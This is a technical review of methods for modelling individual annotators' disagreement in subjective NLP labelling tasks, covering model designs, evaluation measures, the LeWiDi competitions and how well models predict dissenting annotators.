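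Prompting needs little data from each person. The prompts contained between 16 and 35 of an annotator's labels on average, depending on the task. But prompting has trouble using more. The average irony annotator had supplied about 120 training labels, and roughly seven in eight didn't fit. The long prompts also make prediction slow. The 18,693 irony predictions took 23.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or about four and a half seconds each, though the researchers hadn't optimised the code.

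In principle, a new annotator could label twenty posts and the model could then predict their other labels without retraining. Sorensen and Choi call this a potential advantage. The competition didn't test it on irony, for example, because all 506 people in the test data had also supplied training labels. DeMeVa's results are better evidence that it could work, because the team didn't train its models on the competition's annotators.

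### Learning from annotators' reasons

Two of the competition's datasets also record why annotators chose their labels. When DeMeVa added these explanations to the prompts, GPT-4o's error fell by one or two percentage points on both tasks, while Llama's sometimes rose. Explanations could in principle help much more, since they can distinguish annotators who choose the same label for different reasons.

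*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, April 2026) reported a much larger gain. It used the inference dataset, in which four annotators judged whether one statement follows from another and wrote a sentence to justify each label. The classifier joins three vectors end to end, representing the text, the annotator's ID and the annotator's demographics. It then makes a yes-or-no prediction for each of the three possible labels, since annotators could choose more than one.

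A second model, Flan-T5, writes the explanation in the annotator's style. In the "post-hoc" version, it receives a text prompt containing the text being labelled, a description of the annotator and the classifier's predicted probabilities. In the "bridge" version, a small network converts the classifier's internal vector into input for Flan-T5. The reported macro-F1 scores are 92.3 for the post-hoc version and 93.9 for the bridge version, compared with 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations.

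The explanations are unlikely to have caused that increase. In the bridge version, the researchers froze the classifier before they trained the explanation model, so nothing that model learned could improve the classifier. In the post-hoc version, no training signal passes between the two models. The 70.5 also comes from the team's previous paper, so other changes to the classifier or its training may explain the difference. The post-hoc model's training prompts contained the correct labels, the test set had only 50 items, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

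The explanations were moderately close to what the annotators wrote, with semantic similarity scores of 51.0 and 53.4 out of 100. One of the post-hoc explanations contained a sensible reason followed by the classifier's probabilities, which an annotator presumably wouldn't have included. Learning from annotators' reasons remains promising, but this experiment doesn't show that it improves label predictions.

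### How much the annotators should share

The designs differ mainly in how much of the model they train separately for each annotator. The figures below assume an encoder the size of BERT or RoBERTa, and those for output layers also assume a yes-or-no task.

| Design | Extra weights per annotator | Average labels per annotator in the tests | To add someone new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model | 110–125 million | About 4,800 on Gab | Train a whole model |
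| Separate adapters | About 660,000 | 1,120 on HS-Brexit | Train a set of adapters |
| Separate output layer | 769 or 1,538 | About 4,800 on Gab | Train a layer |
| Learned vector | 768 in AART | About 35 to 190 | Learn a vector |
| Generated adapters | About 740 | About 35 to 1,120 | Learn a vector for the second network |
| Earlier labels in a prompt | None | 10 to 35 in each prompt | Collect a few labels |

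These are the amounts of data that researchers happened to have, and nobody has established a minimum for any of the designs.

Fully separate models place no limit on how much two annotators can differ, but each model has to learn the whole task from one person's labels. On Gab, those labels cover only about a sixth of the posts, which may be one reason the ensemble in *Perspectives in Play* apparently learned to answer only "not hateful". A single shared model learns from every label but can't distinguish between annotators.

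Partial pooling, which can also stabilize reliability weights, is a compromise between the two. Suppose annotators call 10% of posts hateful on average, and a new annotator says "hateful" to two posts out of five. An estimate of 40% for this person would rely on only five labels. A partially pooled estimate could count the group average as twenty extra labels, two of them "hateful", which gives (2 + 2)/(5 + 20), or 16%. If the same person had said "hateful" to 200 posts out of 500, the estimate would be 202/520, or about 39%. The group average has less influence as the person's own labels accumulate. AART's penalty on large vectors has a similar effect.

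Xu and Jurgens report that partial pooling did best in both a 2018 comparison of statistical annotation models and a 2013 study of annotators as related tasks. On HS-Brexit, where every annotator had labelled every tweet, Ignatev and colleagues found that fully separate adapters did no better than generated ones, so even annotators with many labels may not need fully separate weights. But a model can also share too much between annotators. In the work on moral judgements, annotators had labelled more than 5,000 tweets each on average, enough to support separate output layers, which predicted their labels much better than the bias-only model did.

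### Predicting groups instead of individuals

When each person has labeled very few items, researchers can pool the labels of people who share a characteristic. Elena Sirotkina did this for the image classifier in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*. Each respondent rated only about 15 of the 1,264 political images on a seven-point scale, but around 65 people rated a typical image, enough to compare some groups.

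The system has a separate classifier for each of 112 comparisons between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or young Democrats and old Republicans. For every image, Sirotkina calculated the gap between the two groups' ratings and used a threshold to label the image "consensus" or "divergence". Several pretrained models convert the image into 1,666 numbers that represent its appearance, the words of an automatic caption, and political content such as police or protest signs. A small neural network uses these numbers to predict whether the groups diverge, but it doesn't predict anyone's rating.

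Sirotkina reports accuracy on whichever of the two classes was harder to predict, taking the median of ten runs on held-out images. Guessing would score 50% or less.

| Comparison | Accuracy on the harder class |
|---|---|
| Democrat and Republican | 68.7% |
| Liberal and conservative | 78.9% |
| Warmer feelings towards Democrats or towards Republicans | 78.5% |
| Democratic women and Republican women | 82.0% |
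| Purely demographic groups, such as women and men | 50% to 58% |

The demographic classifiers failed at least partly because their training labels were noisy. When Sirotkina split each group's respondents in half and calculated the gap twice, the two estimates correlated at 0.74 for party but only 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. An age group might have only seven to ten people per image. The gender gap also changed direction with the topic, with women giving higher ratings on most gun images and men on most LGBTQ+ images.

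For these comparisons, Sirotkina added a model that learns from individual ratings and respondents' characteristics across all the images. It predicts the ratings of two people who differ only in, say, age, and takes the difference. Combining this model with the original classifier raised accuracy to 68.9% for age, 62.0% for gender and 61.0% for education, while income still gave no usable signal. Pooling helps here again because thousands of ratings of different images can reveal a pattern related to age that is hard to detect from seven people's ratings of one image.

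A group model grows only when researchers add comparisons, not when more annotators join. It can also make a prediction for someone who has never labelled anything, if their characteristics are known. But its "consensus" label can hide disagreement within the groups. On post 3, half of the targeted group and a third of the outsiders said "hateful". A classifier with a generous threshold would mark this as consensus because the groups' averages are close.

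Researchers can also group annotators by how they label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains a model for each cluster instead of each person. Its multi-task and multi-label versions outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual annotators, with less training than one model per person would need. The method still combines the clusters' predictions into a single label.

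Clusters like these needn't match any social group. In the table of four posts, T1 agrees with both O3 and T2 on three posts. A clustering method could reasonably put T1 and O3 together, and one model would then represent both T1's view of post 2 and the view of O3, who found the post harmless. New annotators would also have to label some posts before they could be assigned to a cluster, whereas Sirotkina's classifier needs only their answers to a short questionnaire.

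## Measuring a model without a single correct label

Whichever design a team uses, it normally trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score. If the score only counts matches with the majority vote, a version that predicts all five annotators' labels for post 2 scores no higher on that post than one that predicts the majority label for everyone. So even after training on everyone's labels, the team will discard the first version, and lose T1's and T2's view of post 2, if that version makes one extra mistake on another post.

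Teams also build the evaluation measure into training. *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a team that redesigned an earlier model's losses because they didn't match the competition organisers' measures. Another team in the same competition trained on the distance measure the organisers used for scoring, according to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025).

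Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, object that researchers build models to learn from several interpretations and then score most of them against a single label per item. They point out that machine translation researchers gave up this practice long ago, and that the field's standard measures accept several reference translations of a sentence. They also reject a proposal to test models only on items that annotators agree about. Annotators agree on posts 1 and 4, so a model that always gives the majority label matches every annotator there, and such a test would miss all its errors.

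### One label, a distribution or a person

Measures differ mainly in what they compare the model's output with. The traditional ones use a hard label. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model gives the gold label, while F1 concentrates on one category, here "hateful":

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of hateful posts the model flags, FP is the number of harmless posts it flags, and FN is the number of hateful posts it misses. F1 is more informative than accuracy when the category is rare. If 5% of posts are hateful, a model that never flags anything has an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of zero.

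A second group of measures compares the model's predicted distribution q with the soft label p. The last column below gives the score of a model that is certain post 2 is harmless, although 40% of the annotators call it hateful.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect score | Post 2, prediction of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log q<sub>k</sub> | Depends on the labels | Infinite |
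| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan distance | Σ<sub>k</sub> \|p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>\| | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wasserstein distance | Σ<sub>n</sub> \|F<sub>p</sub>(n) − F<sub>q</sub>(n)\| | 0 | 0.4 |

Here m is the midpoint of p and q, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and F(n) is the share of labels at or below point n on an ordered scale. The Jensen–Shannon figure uses base-2 logarithms, so the worst possible score is 1.

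The remaining measures compare a prediction for each annotator with the label that annotator gave. If annotator j gave n<sub>j</sub> labels and the model gets e<sub>j</sub> of them wrong, researchers can average the errors over labels or over the J annotators:

error over labels = Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> n<sub>j</sub>

error over people = (1/J) Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sub>j</sub> / n<sub>j</sub>

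Basile and colleagues describe soft-label scoring as a natural extension of current practice and scoring against each annotator as the more extreme proposal.

### Scoring the four posts

The table below shows scores for four models on the invented example. The third is Model B from the earlier comparison, which predicts the right number of "hateful" labels for post 2 but assigns them to O2 and O3. It is right about only one of the five annotators on that post, and is assumed to be right about all of them on the other three posts.

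| Model | Accuracy on majority labels | Manhattan distance | Accuracy on all 20 labels | Targeted group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the majority label | 100% | 0.4 | 80% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Predicts every soft label perfectly, then applies a 50% cut-off | 100% | 0 | 80% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Model B | 100% | 0 | 80% | 75% | 83.3% |
| Predicts every annotator correctly | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

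Accuracy on the majority labels can't distinguish any of these models. The Manhattan distance, calculated before the cut-off, exposes only the first. Once someone applies the cut-off, the perfect soft-label model makes exactly the same decisions as the majority model, so it serves the targeted group no better. (F1 makes the loss look larger than accuracy does. The majority model finds only five of the nine "hateful" labels, for an F1 of 0.71.)

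When models are scored against individual annotators' labels, the perfect model scores higher than the rest, but Model B and the majority model still have the same overall average. Their group scores differ, but these are easy to misread. The gap between the groups is 29 percentage points for the majority model and 8 for Model B. A team that cared only about narrowing the gap would choose Model B, even though it reverses the targeted group's view of post 2 and makes more mistakes about the outsiders than the majority model does.

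Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness evaluations in this field report such gaps without specifying what outcome would be fair. They suggest adapting definitions from broader fairness research, and also checking whether the predicted annotators agree with one another in the same pattern as the real ones. The majority model would fail this check because it predicts that everyone always agrees. A model that reversed every label would pass while being wrong about everybody, since it would preserve every agreement and disagreement, so the check is useful only alongside a score for each person.

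### What the distances reward

Cross-entropy was the usual soft score for years. Leonardelli and colleagues report that in 2024 Rizzi and colleagues showed it has several counterintuitive properties, and found the Manhattan and Euclidean distances more suitable for yes-or-no labels. Rizzi and colleagues also found that all the measures had limitations with more than two categories.

Average cross-entropy depends partly on how much the annotators disagreed, which makes scores on different datasets hard to compare. For example, a perfect prediction of 40% for post 2 has a cross-entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms. The same prediction for post 4, which nobody finds hateful, is wrong but has a lower, and so better, score of 0.51. Subtracting the score of a perfect prediction corrects for the annotators' disagreement and gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

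It doesn't fix the uneven penalties. On post 2, predictions of 20% and 60% are equally far from the truth, but the first has a cross-entropy of 0.78 and the second 0.75. A prediction of 0% gets an infinite penalty. Software usually avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny number, but the penalty then depends on the number chosen. On post 2, it is 6.4 with one in ten million and 11.1 with one in a trillion. A few such predictions can dominate the average for a test set.

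The Manhattan distance has none of these problems, but it can give a model a better score for leaving out minority views, which matters more to perspectivists. Suppose a model can't distinguish between ten posts. No annotator finds six of them hateful, and 40% of annotators find each of the other four hateful, so the average share is 16%. If the model predicts 16% for all ten, its average Manhattan distance is 0.38. If it predicts 0%, the distance falls to 0.32, and a lower distance is a better score.

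Cross-entropy and the sum of squared differences are both lowest at 16% in this example. Unlike cross-entropy, the sum of squared differences never becomes infinite, which arguably makes it safer when objections are rare.

On rating scales, neither the Manhattan distance nor cross-entropy reflects how far apart two ratings are. The Wasserstein distance does, but its maximum depends on the length of the scale, so researchers can't compare its scores on a six-point dataset with those on an eleven-point one.

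### Judging a single decision

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that soft scores miss what users experience. Users see a single decision, such as whether YouTube lets a video earn advertising money or whether a commenting platform removes a comment. A model can predict the share of objectors perfectly and still lead to decisions that many people reject. Gordon and colleagues therefore ask what each annotator would think of the system's decision.

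Comparing a model's decision with the raw labels would penalize the model for annotators' slips. Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label as the one they would choose most often if they labelled the same item many times. They then estimate p<sub>flip</sub>, the probability that a recorded label differs from the primary one. Many crowdsourcing projects repeat some questions to check workers' attention, and the researchers use the repeated answers to make this estimate. If a dataset has no repeats, they approximate p<sub>flip</sub> from patterns in the table of items and labels.

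Repeated answers can be used to estimate how often labels are slips. Under the simplified assumption that every label has the same independent probability p of being a slip, a person's two answers to the same yes-or-no question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators contradicted themselves on 25.6% of the contentious offensive-language items, which would put p at about 15%. The deconvolution uses such estimates to separate stable opinions from slips, then compares the system's decision with those opinions.

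"The Disagreement Deconvolution" applies its correction for annotator disagreement to comment toxicity, where developers often report the ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5. Models had reached 0.95 against aggregated labels. After the correction, even an imaginary classifier that matched every aggregated label would reach only 0.73. The abstract presents this as a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures belong to different classifiers. The imaginary one would score 1 before the correction, so its score would fall by 0.27 rather than 0.22.

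The same thing happens on the four posts, even without correcting for slips. A classifier that outputs the majority label has an AUC of 1 against the majority labels and 0.78 against the twenty individual labels. A perfect soft-label model would reach 0.88 because it ranks posts 2 and 3 above post 4, but it loses this advantage if it outputs only yes or no.

Gordon and colleagues found that the correction made little difference for tasks such as object recognition, which supports their view that contested judgements cause the drop. They also cite a set of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92% between coders. That agreement came largely from tweets that hardly anyone would object to. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech by a majority of coders, and 1.3% by all of them, so at least one coder dissented on about three-quarters of the tweets that the majority considered hateful.

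Their score shows how many annotators would accept a decision, but it doesn't by itself show which ones would reject it. It also treats any stable answer as an opinion, even when an annotator gives that answer because they miss the same coded insult every time.

### People who labelled a little and people who labelled a lot

Everyone in the invented example labelled all four posts, so averaging accuracy over labels or over people gives the same result. The two averages can differ greatly in MultiDomain Agreement, where workers labelled between one and 1,988 tweets. If a model correctly predicted 90% of the busiest worker's labels and 50% of the labels from someone who gave ten, its accuracy would be almost 90% averaged over their combined labels, but 70% averaged over the two people.

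*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluation framework that reports a model's performance over all labels, as well as averages over people, texts and demographic traits. On MultiDomain Agreement, a RoBERTa model that made the same prediction for every annotator had an F1 of 0.665 over all labels, 0.591 averaged over people and 0.500 averaged over texts. Someone who saw only the first figure would overestimate how well the model predicts a typical person's labels.

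Averages of F1 need some caution, because F1 can be undefined for a single text or a person with few labels. No annotator calls post 4 hateful, so a model that correctly predicts "not hateful" for all of them has no true positives, false positives or false negatives, and its F1 for that post is zero divided by zero. Common software counts this as zero by default, which gives a perfect prediction the worst possible score and can lower the average over texts.

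Lo and colleagues also separate the "annotators", who supply most of the training labels, from the "users", whose labels test the model. This is closer to real use than testing on the annotators, because most people who use a platform have never annotated anything for it. In one version of the test, the model receives a new user's traits, such as age group and nationality. In another, it receives an ID instead. Because an ID carries no information about an unknown user, the model also receives a few of that user's labels during or after training.

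By default, texts in the test set don't appear in the training set. In a variant, the model can train on other annotators' labels for the test texts. This is a fair test for a platform that wants to predict how a new user will react to a post that annotators have already judged, but a model that scores well on it may still do poorly on new posts.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, gave the same network five kinds of information about annotators, including IDs, demographic profiles and averages of the texts that each person had given a particular label. No kind was best on every dataset and measure. For sarcasm ratings, using only the ID gave the highest AUC of the five (67.2) and the lowest F1 (23.1).

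The principle is sound, but many of the differences are too small to support a ranking. The five F1 scores for sarcasm lie within 0.7 points of one another, and Sarumi and colleagues report no significance tests. Rankings also changed even when the measure stayed the same. On irony, the method that combined demographic profiles with labelling habits had the lowest error rate of the five on the development data (0.318) and the highest on the test data (0.353). Always giving the most frequent label produces an error rate of 0.316 on the test data, and none of the five methods beat it.

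### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The competition that Sarumi and colleagues entered is part of the Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) series. The series' organisers changed both the tasks and the evaluation measures over three editions.

| Edition | Data | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Texts and photographs, with humour as the only subjective task | F1 on hard labels, cross-entropy on soft labels |
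| 2023 | Texts labelled for hate speech, abuse, offensiveness and misogyny | F1 on hard labels, cross-entropy on soft labels |
| 2025 | Texts labelled for irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference | Distances from soft labels, errors on each annotator's labels |

The 2023 edition moved to subjective tasks but kept the old measures. After taking part, Vitsakis and colleagues concluded that these measures captured the overall level of disagreement, and that stronger forms of perspectivism would need new ones. Lo and colleagues similarly criticize the whole series for relying on cross-entropy, but that was no longer true in 2025.

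That year the organisers dropped hard labels and scored soft labels and individual annotators' labels in separate tracks. On the soft-label track, they used the Manhattan distance for irony and inference, and the Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase ratings. On the "perspectivist" track, the error on irony item i was the share of its a annotators whom the model got wrong:

ER(i) = (1/a) Σ<sub>k</sub> |t<sub>ik</sub> − p<sub>ik</sub>|

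where t<sub>ik</sub> is annotator k's label, 0 or 1, and p<sub>ik</sub> is the prediction. For ratings, the organisers also divided each difference by s, the range of the scale:

NAD(i) = (1/a) Σ<sub>k</sub> |t<sub>ik</sub> − p<sub>ik</sub>| / s

For one paraphrase item, the four annotators rated how similar "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. A model that predicted 1 for all of them would be wrong by 2, 4, 4 and 3 points, an average of 3.25. Dividing by the range of 10 gives an error of 0.325. To do well on this item, a model has to predict which two annotators consider the questions similar.

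The perspectivist track passes the evaluation stage of the stage-by-stage test, because swapping two people's predictions can change the score. But the organisers average within each item first and then over items, which differs from both averages above. Irony items had between two and 21 annotators, so a wrong prediction counts more than ten times as much on an item with two annotators as on an item with 21. Under this scoring, Model B and the majority model would tie on the four posts, with an error of 0.2. The leaderboards also give no scores for separate groups.

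The inference track's scoring is also flawed, because it can reward a model for predicting no label. Annotators could choose more than one of the three labels, so the organisers score each label as a separate yes-or-no question. If an annotator chose only "neutral", a model that predicts "entailment" gets two of the three questions wrong, while a model that predicts no label gets only one wrong. For annotators who chose one label, a model that is less than 50% sure of its best guess therefore scores better on average by leaving the answer blank.

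Small test sets also make some rankings uncertain. The organisers used a significance test to identify ties, and on the 50 paraphrase pairs they counted Wasserstein distances of 0.98 and 1.20 as a tie. They acknowledge that the competition didn't test how well the systems would predict new people's labels.

### Seven requirements

Low error for each annotator doesn't show whether a model captures why people disagree or can explain the disagreement to a user. Khurana and colleagues propose seven requirements for models of subjective tasks and review 64 papers to see which of them researchers evaluate. The counts below come from their published list, which has only 63 entries.

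| Requirement | What it could mean for the four posts | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise when an item needs several views | Treat posts 2 and 3 differently from posts 1 and 4 | 7 |
| Recognise the type of subjectivity | Tell missing context from a difference of opinion | 3 |
| Recognise the reason for it | Find the words in post 2 that divide the groups | 6 |
| Predict the judgements accurately | Predict the labels or their distribution | 57 |
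| Match how common each view is | Give "hateful" 40% on post 2 | 5 |
| Represent all perspectives | Include T1's and T2's view | 14 |
| Express the views without hampering the user | Show a moderator the disagreement in a usable form | 0 |

Nearly all the papers test prediction, and just over half test nothing else. Khurana and colleagues apply the second and third requirements more strictly in their text than in their list. In the text, they count no paper as explicitly evaluating the type of subjectivity, and only one as evaluating the reason for it. That paper tested whether a model could produce and recognise different readings of an ambiguous sentence. Other papers looked at which words influenced a prediction, or compared a model's performance on items that people had sorted by cause.

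Prediction scores can be misleading if a model fails an earlier requirement. A model that wrongly attributes T1's and O1's disagreement over the ambiguous "b*tch" sentence to T1's sensitivity might still predict both labels correctly, but it could make wrong predictions when the surrounding conversation makes the meaning clear. Khurana and colleagues found no paper that examined how failing one requirement affects the later ones.

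Some requirements also conflict. A list of every perspective may be too long to use, and shortening it means deciding whether to include a view held by one person. Khurana and colleagues don't settle this, because usefulness depends on the user and the situation. They suggest borrowing methods from human–computer interaction, where researchers study how people respond to what a system shows them.

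Their counts are approximate. They describe the search as indicative, and only one author classified each paper, although the authors compared their decisions on about a tenth of the total. They also counted only each paper's stated evaluation goals, so a paper that measured the distance from soft labels might not count as testing how well a model matches the frequency of each view. This rule may partly explain the low figure for that requirement. The zero for expressing views to users is harder to explain this way, since testing that would normally require a user study.

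## What the comparisons found, and whose views are predicted badly

Vitsakis and colleagues directly tested whether keeping annotators separate improves predictions. For the 2023 competition, they trained two models on the same data, one that kept annotators separate and one that didn't, and the model that kept them separate did worse.

### One output against one output per annotator

The team trained two versions of BERT on each of the competition's four datasets, one with a single output and one with an output layer for each annotator. For the second version, they derived the soft label from the annotator layers' predictions. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older and much simpler classifier that uses only word frequencies.

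| Dataset | Cross-entropy, SVM | Cross-entropy, single output | Cross-entropy, output per annotator | F1, SVM | F1, single output | F1, output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| ArMIS | 2.57 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| MultiDomain Agreement | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

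The per-annotator model had a worse (higher) cross-entropy than the single-output model on all four datasets. Even the SVM beat it on three of them.

Among other explanations, Vitsakis and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small, since the design had originally worked on sets of roughly 30,000 to 60,000 items and ArMIS had only 657 tweets for training. Dataset size may explain the poor scores, but not the gap between the two models, which was smallest on ArMIS and largest on MultiDomain Agreement, the biggest dataset. They also point to annotators who labeled few items. This fits MultiDomain Agreement better, because most of its 819 output layers had very few labels to learn from.

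They also suspect that the annotators' losses conflicted, since a change to BERT that helps T1's layer can hurt O1's. During training, the individual losses fluctuated widely while their sum stayed fairly stable, which is consistent with such a conflict.

Their last explanation is that the competition's measures reward models of the overall distribution. That is true of the measures, but the team didn't report how well the model predicted individual labels, so we can't tell from the table whether it captured any annotator's perspective.

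There are also signs that the training went wrong. A program that predicts 50% for every item has a cross-entropy of 0.69, however the annotators labeled the items. The per-annotator model did worse than that on three datasets, and the single-output model did worse on ArMIS. Rounding each prediction to a label may account for some of this. If the team counted predicted labels to get the soft label, three identical predictions for an ArMIS tweet would put the other category at zero, which the scoring apparently replaced with one in a trillion. If one of the three annotators had in fact chosen that category, this would add 9.2 to the tweet's cross-entropy.

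The F1 scores on HS-Brexit are stranger. The organisers' baseline scored 0.89, and both BERT models scored about half that. Vitsakis and colleagues say they used micro-averaged F1, which for yes-or-no labels is the same as accuracy. Both models would then have been wrong more often than right, on a dataset where nearly all the labels are "not hateful". It is more likely that they averaged the F1 scores of the two categories, and both models may have learned to label every tweet "not hateful". If 89% of the test tweets have that label, this would give an F1 of 0.94 on one category and zero on the other, for an average of 0.47.

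The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, is also odd. The paper gives it as 1<sup>−8</sup>, which equals 1 and presumably means 10<sup>−8</sup>. Developers usually train BERT with a rate more than a thousand times higher. On HS-Brexit, 100 passes through the data in batches of 64 make about 1,300 steps. With a rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, a typical weight could move by only about 0.000013 in that many steps, and the new output layers would stay close to their random starting values. But the single-output model's F1 of 0.78 on ArMIS suggests that it did learn something, so the reported learning rate may be a misprint.

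On ConvAbuse and MultiDomain Agreement, the team also tried counting only the predictions for people who had labelled the item. This should have helped, but the scores got worse. Consistent with the earlier results, the outputs may have contained little information about individuals, in which case averaging all of them would have smoothed out some of the noise.

So the experiment is weak evidence against keeping annotators separate, but better evidence that a separate output layer for each one is hard to train. A later comparison supports the second conclusion. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret the unstated connection between two sentences, such as a reason ("because") or a contrast ("whereas"). Their 164 crowd workers supplied about 450 labels each on average, and each item received about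 ten labels. The researchers grouped the labels into either 5 broad categories or 17 finer ones, and built every model on RoBERTa-base.

| Model | Individual labels correct, 5 categories | Individual labels correct, 17 categories | Manhattan distance, 5 categories | Manhattan distance, 17 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 44% | 28% | 0.570 | 1.126 |
| Trained on soft labels | 46% | 29% | 0.547 | 0.878 |
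| Output layer per annotator | 34% | 10% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Learned annotator vectors | 84% | 44% | 0.367 | 1.187 |

The model with separate output layers predicted individuals' labels less accurately than a model that gives the same answer for everyone. The model with learned vectors, trained on the same labels, did far better. Its 84% is surprisingly high for such an ambiguous task, and a replication by another team would be useful. Whether keeping annotators separate improves predictions therefore depends heavily on the model's design.

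The best method also depends on what the developers want to predict. With 17 categories, the vectors still did best on individual labels, but the soft-label model came much closer to the overall distribution. A platform that only needs to know how divided people are might do better with soft labels in that case.

### The 2025 competition

Two years later, systems that predicted individual annotators' labels led both tracks of the Learning with Disagreements competition. Leonardelli and colleagues report that Opt-ICL, DeMeVa, twinhter and McMaster took the top four places, in that order, on both the soft-label and perspectivist leaderboards. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa showed language models an annotator's earlier labels. Twinhter is a BERT model trained on pairs of a text and an annotator, and McMaster added demographic information to RoBERTa.

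For each task, the table compares the best score among teams that entered both tracks with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better, but the two tracks use different measures.

| Task | Soft labels: best | Soft labels: baseline | Individuals: best | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 (Opt-ICL) | 1.170 | 0.156 (Opt-ICL) | 0.239 |
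| Irony | 0.422 (Opt-ICL) | 0.518 | 0.289 (Opt-ICL) | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 (twinhter) | 3.231 | 0.080 (twinhter) | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 (twinhter) | 0.595 | 0.124 (twinhter) | 0.345 |

The small BERT model beat the large language models at predicting individual annotators' labels on the last two tasks, where the same four people had supplied all the labels. The organisers attribute this to the annotators' written explanations, which all three leading teams used on those tasks. But an explanation can reveal the label it justifies, so these wins would mean much less if the inputs included the explanations for the test items.

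The top three systems all calculated their soft labels from their predictions for individuals, so it makes sense that the same systems led both tracks. Their success shows that this approach can work, contrary to what the 2023 result suggested. The change of measures probably helped, since the distances used in 2025 don't impose huge penalties when a predicted share is zero.

But a team can predict soft labels well without modeling individual annotators. PromotionGo, which entered only the soft-label track for irony, used no explicit information about annotators and tied with Opt-ICL for first place, with a distance of 0.428.

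Predicting individuals was harder. On irony, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the most-frequent baseline, and it reduced the error by just 9%. That baseline came fifth overall on the perspectivist track, although some teams below it had skipped a dataset and received a random baseline's score for it. The organisers suspect irony was difficult because it had so many annotators (506), but that can't be the whole explanation, since sarcasm had 872 and Opt-ICL reduced the error there by 35%.

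None of these averages shows whether a system predicted dissenters as well as it predicted everyone else.

### Annotators who disagree with the rest

Lowmanstone and colleagues looked for this difference by running 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measuring each algorithm's error separately for every annotator with labels in the test data. The algorithms include models with an output layer per annotator, methods adapted from recommender systems, and simple averages. The datasets cover subjects including hate speech, sentiment, politeness and emotion.

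The researchers measured how much each annotator disagreed with the others. For each text a person had labelled, they calculated the proportion of its other annotators who chose a different label, then averaged these proportions across all the texts that person had labelled. On the four invented posts, T1 disagrees with three of the other four annotators on posts 2 and 3 and with nobody on posts 1 and 4, for a score of 0.375. O1's score is 0.25.

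They then fitted the regression

Y<sub>mda</sub> = α<sub>md</sub> + β<sub>D</sub>D<sub>da</sub> + β<sub>S</sub>S<sub>da</sub> + γC<sub>da</sub> + ε<sub>mda</sub>

where Y<sub>mda</sub> is the error of algorithm m on annotator a in dataset d. It is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating scale's range, which makes different scales comparable. D is the annotator's disagreement score, S is the share of texts the annotator didn't label, and C adjusts for how many of their labels were in the test set. All three are in standard deviations from the dataset's mean. The term α<sub>md</sub> absorbs how well each algorithm does on each dataset overall, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset.

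| One standard deviation more | Change in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other annotators | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Texts left unlabelled | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

So the algorithms predicted dissenters worse, but did not do significantly worse on annotators who gave fewer labels. For yes-or-no labels, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong predictions in every hundred. That isn't huge, but it is the increase for one standard deviation, and the people perspectivists worry about most may be two or three standard deviations from the mean.

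Some of this relationship is true by definition. One of the 15 algorithms, called Example Mean, predicts the average of the other labels on the same text. With yes-or-no labels, its error on a label is exactly the square of the share of other annotators who disagreed. On post 2 that would be 0.75², or 0.56, for T1 and 0.5², or 0.25, for O1. Another baseline gives the whole dataset's average to everyone, so it also tends to miss people with unusual opinions. (The third uses the annotator's own average, which at least differs between people.)

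Lowmanstone and colleagues repeated the regression six times, leaving out one family of algorithms each time, and the result hardly changed, so the simple averages alone didn't produce it. A few unusual datasets didn't produce it either, since the coefficient remained reliably positive when the researchers resampled the 16 dataset families 10,000 times. But each regression still pools several kinds of algorithm, so they don't show how large the effect is for any one kind, such as models with an output layer per annotator. The researchers also left out prompted language models because of their cost, so the result may not apply to systems like Opt-ICL.

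### Why dissenters are harder to predict

The study is correlational, so a higher error for dissenters doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithms neglect minority views. Some dissenters may be careless, and nobody can predict random clicks. Others may be careful but inconsistent, like the people who changed about a quarter of their labels on contentious items after two weeks.

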